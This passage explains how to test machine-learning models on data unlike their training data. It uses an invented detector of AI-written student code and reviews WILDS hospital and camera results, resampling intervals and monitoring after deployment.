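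Fomin warns that doing well on left-out datasets is not evidence that a model can resist adaptive attackers. A new hospital or website differs from the training data for reasons unrelated to the model, whereas an attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Even an attacker who doesn't adapt can succeed by trying repeatedly. The probe's detection rate on AdvBench was 90.8%. If an attacker sent ten versions of a request and the probe caught each independently with that probability, at least one would get through 62% of the time. A real attacker can also learn from the versions that fail.

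## How should a test be built for data the model has never seen?

Suppose a company wants to sell schools a detector of AI-written programming homework. It has no homework to train on, so it uses 20,000 Python programs from four contest websites. Contestants wrote half, and four language models wrote the other half as solutions to the same problems. All figures for this company are invented, but one of the real detectors that Orel and colleagues trained on contest code scored almost 49 points lower on general software.

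### Writing down the claim

Before splitting any data, the company writes down what it wants to be able to tell its customers:

*At schools that gave us no data, during the next school year, the detector will flag on average at most 5% of the programs that students write themselves, and at least half of those that a language model writes.*

Fixing the measure and the limits now stops the company from picking a flattering one later. The sentence also implies that the students, assignments, schools and school year will be new, and so will the AI models, because students switch to whatever is current. The programming language will stay the same, since the company will only sell to schools that teach Python.

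Contest programs can't support this claim by themselves, so the company recruits 12 schools for testing. At each one, 50 students write four programs each in a supervised classroom, and newer language models write another 200 programs for the same assignments. The company doesn't use homework from before AI assistants existed, though it would be cheaper to collect, because the human programs would then all be older than the AI ones. That age difference would create a shortcut, as it did for Android malware. Supervision also has a drawback, because students may write differently at home, where they have more time and can search the web. The test relies on this difference being small.

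### Choosing the split from the claim

The company then lists everything two programs can share and decides which of these the training and test data must not share.

| What will be new in deployment | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Only the programs | Randomly chosen programs |
| Students | Everything by the same student |
| Assignments | Every solution to the same assignment, including the AI-written ones |
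| Schools | Everything from the same school |
| School year | Everything after a chosen date |
| AI models | Everything by the same family of models |
| All of these | New schools with their own assignments, in a later year, with newer AI models |

The company's claim belongs in the last row. Testing each change separately and adding up the losses could give the wrong answer, because changes can interact. In one of the ten *WILDS* datasets, a model identifies how people use land from satellite images. Its accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the images also came from later years than the training data.

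A combined test can't show which change caused a drop in performance. The company can look for the cause with extra splits of the contest data, for example by leaving out one language model at a time. These splits help improve the detector, but they don't replace the test on new schools.

### Cleaning the data

Next, the company searches all the programs for near-copies, ignoring comments and variable names. It removes 1,300 from the contest data. It also finds that two schools use the same worksheet, so it keeps those schools together in every later step. Some teachers also hand out starter code. The company gives the same code to the language models, because the code would reveal the label if only the students' programs contained it.

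To avoid test snooping, the company uses only the training programs to fit any preparation step that learns from the data, such as choosing which words to count. Fixed rules, such as deleting comments, can safely run on all the programs.

### Keeping some schools for selection and others for the final test

The company assigns four schools at random to selection and eight to the final test. It uses the selection schools to compare versions of the detector and to set the threshold. It does not use the test schools until it has made every choice. A 1997 paper that Dhar and colleagues reviewed already recommended keeping tuning separate from testing. If the company changes the detector after seeing the final result, those eight schools have become selection schools, and it needs new ones for the next test.

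Sources set aside for choosing a model's settings, such as a group of schools, are useful only if they resemble the sources where the model will be used. In *WILDS*, choosing settings on a source used for neither training nor testing worked as well as choosing them on data from the training sources, or better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found in DomainBed that data from the training sources worked better. *WILDS* suggests that the number of sources may explain the difference, since many of its datasets have far more sources than DomainBed's do.

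### Reporting the scores side by side

The company has two candidates, a neural network and a linear classifier. It also runs one baseline that uses only program length and another that uses only metadata, to check for marks in the files. It trains all four on contest code twice, once with a random split and once with a split where no author appears in both the training and test sets. It then runs the models from the second split on code from the eight schools. Half of the programs in each test are AI-written, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

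| | Random split of contest code | Author-disjoint split of contest code | Eight new schools (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 98% | 95% | 74% (68% to 80%) |
| Linear classifier | 94% | 93% | 79% (76% to 82%) |
| Program length only | 71% | 71% | 52% |
| Better candidate | Network | Network | Linear classifier |
| Supported conclusion | How well it does on more programs by these contestants | How well it does on new contestants from these websites | How well it does at schools like these eight, with these AI models |

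A company that chose a detector using either of the first two columns alone would sell the wrong one. The author-disjoint split lowers the network's score by only 3 points, but the change from contests to schools lowers it by another 21. One reason for the loss, as the baseline shows, is that length is a fairly good clue in contests but almost useless in schools.

The results for each school reveal more than the average does.

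| School | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, accuracy (%) | 88 | 82 | 79 | 76 | 72 | 70 | 66 | 59 | 74 |
| Linear classifier, accuracy (%) | 84 | 83 | 80 | 81 | 77 | 79 | 76 | 72 | 79 |
| Linear classifier, student programs flagged (%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

The company calculates the intervals by resampling schools. It draws eight schools at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their scores. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Resampling the 3,200 programs instead would give a misleading margin of only 1.5 points for the network's score. With only eight schools, even the interval from resampling schools is somewhat too narrow. The formula used earlier for Fomin's 17 datasets gives 66% to 82%.

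The two detectors' intervals overlap, but both were tested at the same schools, so the company should resample the per-school differences between them. The linear classifier scores 5 points higher on average, with an interval from about 1 to 9, and it does better at seven of the eight schools.

The results still don't quite support the company's claim. The detector catches 62% of the AI-written programs, well over half. It flags 4% of the students' own programs on average, but the interval runs from about 2% to 6%, so the true average could be above the promised 5%. At school H, it flags 9%. The company can raise the threshold, test more schools or promise less.

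Even if the linear classifier met the claim, a flag would not prove cheating. If a language model wrote 100 of 1,000 homework programs, the classifier would flag 62 of those and 36 of the 900 that students wrote, so more than a third of the flagged students would be innocent.

### How *WILDS* separates hospitals and cameras

Two of the *WILDS* datasets follow much the same plan with real data. They are Camelyon17, the tumour-finding task described earlier, and iWildCam, in which a model identifies the animal in photographs from automatic cameras. iWildCam uses macro-F1 as its score, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

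| | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 hospitals, 302,436 images | 243 cameras, 129,809 photographs |
| Selection | 1 other hospital, 34,904 images | 32 other cameras, 14,961 photographs |
| Final test | 1 other hospital, 85,054 images | 48 other cameras, 42,791 photographs |
| In-distribution data | 33,560 images from the training slides | 8,154 photographs from the training cameras, on other days |
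| In-distribution score | 93.2% accuracy | 47.0 macro-F1 |
| Score on the final test | 70.3% accuracy | 31.0 macro-F1 |

The tumour images come from only 50 microscope slides, ten per hospital. The in-distribution images come from the same slides as the training images, so the 22.9-point gap combines the effects of new slides and a new hospital. Holding out whole slides from the training hospitals would have separated the two effects.

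The dataset also has only one test hospital, which the team chose because its images looked the most distinctive. The 70.3% accuracy there therefore describes a hard case, and a single hospital can't show how much hospitals vary. Accuracy was 84.9% on the selection hospital, but that figure is slightly inflated because the team used this hospital to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on the test hospital also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten random seeds, so *WILDS* calls for researchers to report ten runs for this dataset.

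To check whether the test hospital's images were simply harder, the team moved one of its ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The model's unfamiliarity with the hospital therefore explains at least half of the gap, and probably more, since one slide is a small sample of the hospital's images.

iWildCam is better designed for estimating an average, because the team assigned its cameras to training, selection and testing at random. The choice of measure matters here too. Macro-F1 fell by 16 points on new cameras, but ordinary accuracy fell by only about 4, from 75.7% to 71.6%. A conservation group looking for endangered species should care more about the first figure. Even that may be too high for some uses, because the team removed test photographs of species that were missing from the training data.

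### What has changed since *WILDS*

The gap between training and unseen hospitals on Camelyon17 has nearly closed for the strongest models, but not for the original kind of network. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) reran the standard baseline in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, and it scored 0.966 on the training hospitals but 0.787 and 0.673 on the two held-out ones. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) tested eight large pre-trained networks by training a linear classifier on each network's features at one hospital and testing it at another, for all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals. AUC at the new hospital ranged from 0.849 for CLIP, which learned from general web images, to 0.995 for Virchow2, which learned from tissue images.

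*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten pathology foundation models and found that all of them still strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. When they misclassified a cancer, it was often because the image resembled images of another cancer type from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later analysis of 20 models, which found that none was fully robust to a change of centre.

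The two sets of results are compatible. Koyun took equal numbers of tumour and normal images from every hospital, so a model could not use the hospital as a shortcut to predict whether an image showed a tumour. An AUC of 0.995 is good evidence that models can recognise tumours at new hospitals when the training data are balanced in this way, but weaker evidence that they can when the data are unbalanced.

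*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) still reports a gap on iWildCam, where an ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP model had a macro-F1 of 47.2 on known cameras and 35.6 on new ones. The paper's own method, which had the best score on new cameras, reached 49.6 and 38.1. The ordinary CLIP model beats the original *WILDS* network by only 0.2 points on known cameras but by 4.6 points on new ones, so the in-distribution score alone would have shown almost no progress.

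### When there is only one source

Many developers have data from far fewer sources than 12 schools or 323 cameras. If the company had data from only one contest website, it could still hold out the latest year, the hardest problems or all contestants from one country. A large drop in score on any of these would be a warning, but a steady score would be weak evidence of how the model would perform in schools, because every program would still come from the same website.

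A small sample from outside is worth more. Suppose the company obtains 200 labelled programs from schools and the detector gets 80% of them right. If the programs are independent, the standard error is

sqrt(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028,

so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. That is too wide to separate two similar detectors, but easily narrow enough to show that a score of 98% on contest code doesn't carry over.

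The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate precisely, because only the human-written programs count towards it. If students wrote 100 of the 200 programs and the detector flags four of those 100, the interval runs from about 1% to 10%. Even if it flags none of them, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

It also matters where the 200 programs come from. In the invented results above, the network's true accuracy varies between schools with a standard deviation of about 9 points. If all 200 programs come from one randomly chosen school, the standard error for the average over schools is

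sqrt(9² + 3.1²) = 9.5 points,

where 3.1 is the sampling error from 200 programs. With 20 programs from each of ten schools, it is

sqrt(9²/10 + 3.1²) = 4.2 points.

The same amount of labelling therefore gives a margin of about 8 points instead of 19. For the same reason, the company should take only one program per student within each school.

If even this is impossible, the company can narrow its claim to one its data can support, such as "detects AI-written entries on this contest website". The website's organisers might pay for a detector that does this.

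### Predicting performance without labels

Schools could easily send thousands of unlabelled programs, but an estimate of the detector's accuracy based on those can be too high. One method uses the model's confidence. Suppose that on held-out contest programs the network's accuracy is 95%, and its confidence is above 0.80 for 95% of the programs. If its confidence is above 0.80 for 91% of the school programs, the company would estimate its accuracy on them at 91%. In the invented example the true figure is 74%, because a network that relies on a contest shortcut can have high confidence in wrong answers.

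*ODP-Bench* compared ten methods of this general kind on 29 test datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the Spearman correlation between the models' predicted and true rankings, and counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Test data | Effective methods, out of ten | Highest rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial damage | 9 | 0.99 |
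| Objects against new backgrounds (NICO++) | 9 | 0.97 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 2 | 0.80 |
| Chest X-rays, women with a disease (CheXpert) | 1 | 0.78 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0 | 0.67 |

The methods worked well on artificial damage, which most earlier studies had used to test them, and on some natural changes such as new backgrounds, but they often failed on other natural changes. Measuring how often models agree with each other gave a correlation of 0.99 on the damaged pictures but −0.64 on Camelyon17, where the models it ranked highest tended to be the worst. A developer without labels can't tell which of these cases applies. The correlations also reflect only the order of the models, so a method could rank every model correctly and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 20 points.

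Adjusting the model's confidence beforehand may not help. Koyun found that a correction fitted on the original data was harmful when the classifier transferred poorly. It is better to use unlabelled data to choose what to label, for instance by finding schools whose programs look least like the training data.

### Checking labelled samples after deployment

Once schools use the detector, the company should keep measuring its accuracy. Each term, the company draws 200 submissions at random, and teachers ask the students to explain their programs or rewrite part of them under supervision. The sample has to include programs that the detector did not flag, because otherwise the company would never find the AI-written programs that the detector misses.

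If language models write 10% of homework, such a sample contains about 180 honest programs and 20 AI-written ones. That is enough for a rough check on false alarms, since seven false alarms among the 180 would give an interval from about 2% to 8%. But with only 20 AI-written programs, the detection rate would have a margin of error of about 21 points, so the company would have to pool data from several terms to estimate it.

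The labelled sample can also show whether AI use is growing. Vadlamani and colleagues build on a technique called prediction-powered inference, which combines a few labelled items with many unlabelled ones:

estimated share = (share flagged among the unlabelled programs) + (average of true label minus prediction among the labelled ones).

Labels and predictions are 1 for AI-written and 0 for human. Suppose the detector flags 9.8% of 5,000 unlabelled programs. Among the 200 labelled ones, it misses eight AI-written programs and wrongly flags seven human ones, so the correction is (8 − 7)/200 = 0.5%. Adding this to 9.8% gives an estimated AI-written share of 10.3%. The estimate is unbiased even if the detector is poor, as long as both samples are random draws from the same homework.

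A poor detector makes the corrected estimate less precise. Here the standard error is 2.0 points, barely better than the 2.1 from the 200 labels alone. With a detector that caught 95% of AI-written programs and flagged 0.5% of human-written ones, it would be 0.8. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore adapt the model to the new source before applying the correction. They split the labelled items into parts and rotate them, so that they never correct a version of the model using items it was trained on.

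Each time a new language model is released, the company can have the model solve the assignments from the 12 schools and count how many of the solutions the detector flags. This tests the detector against one kind of change without waiting for students to submit work.
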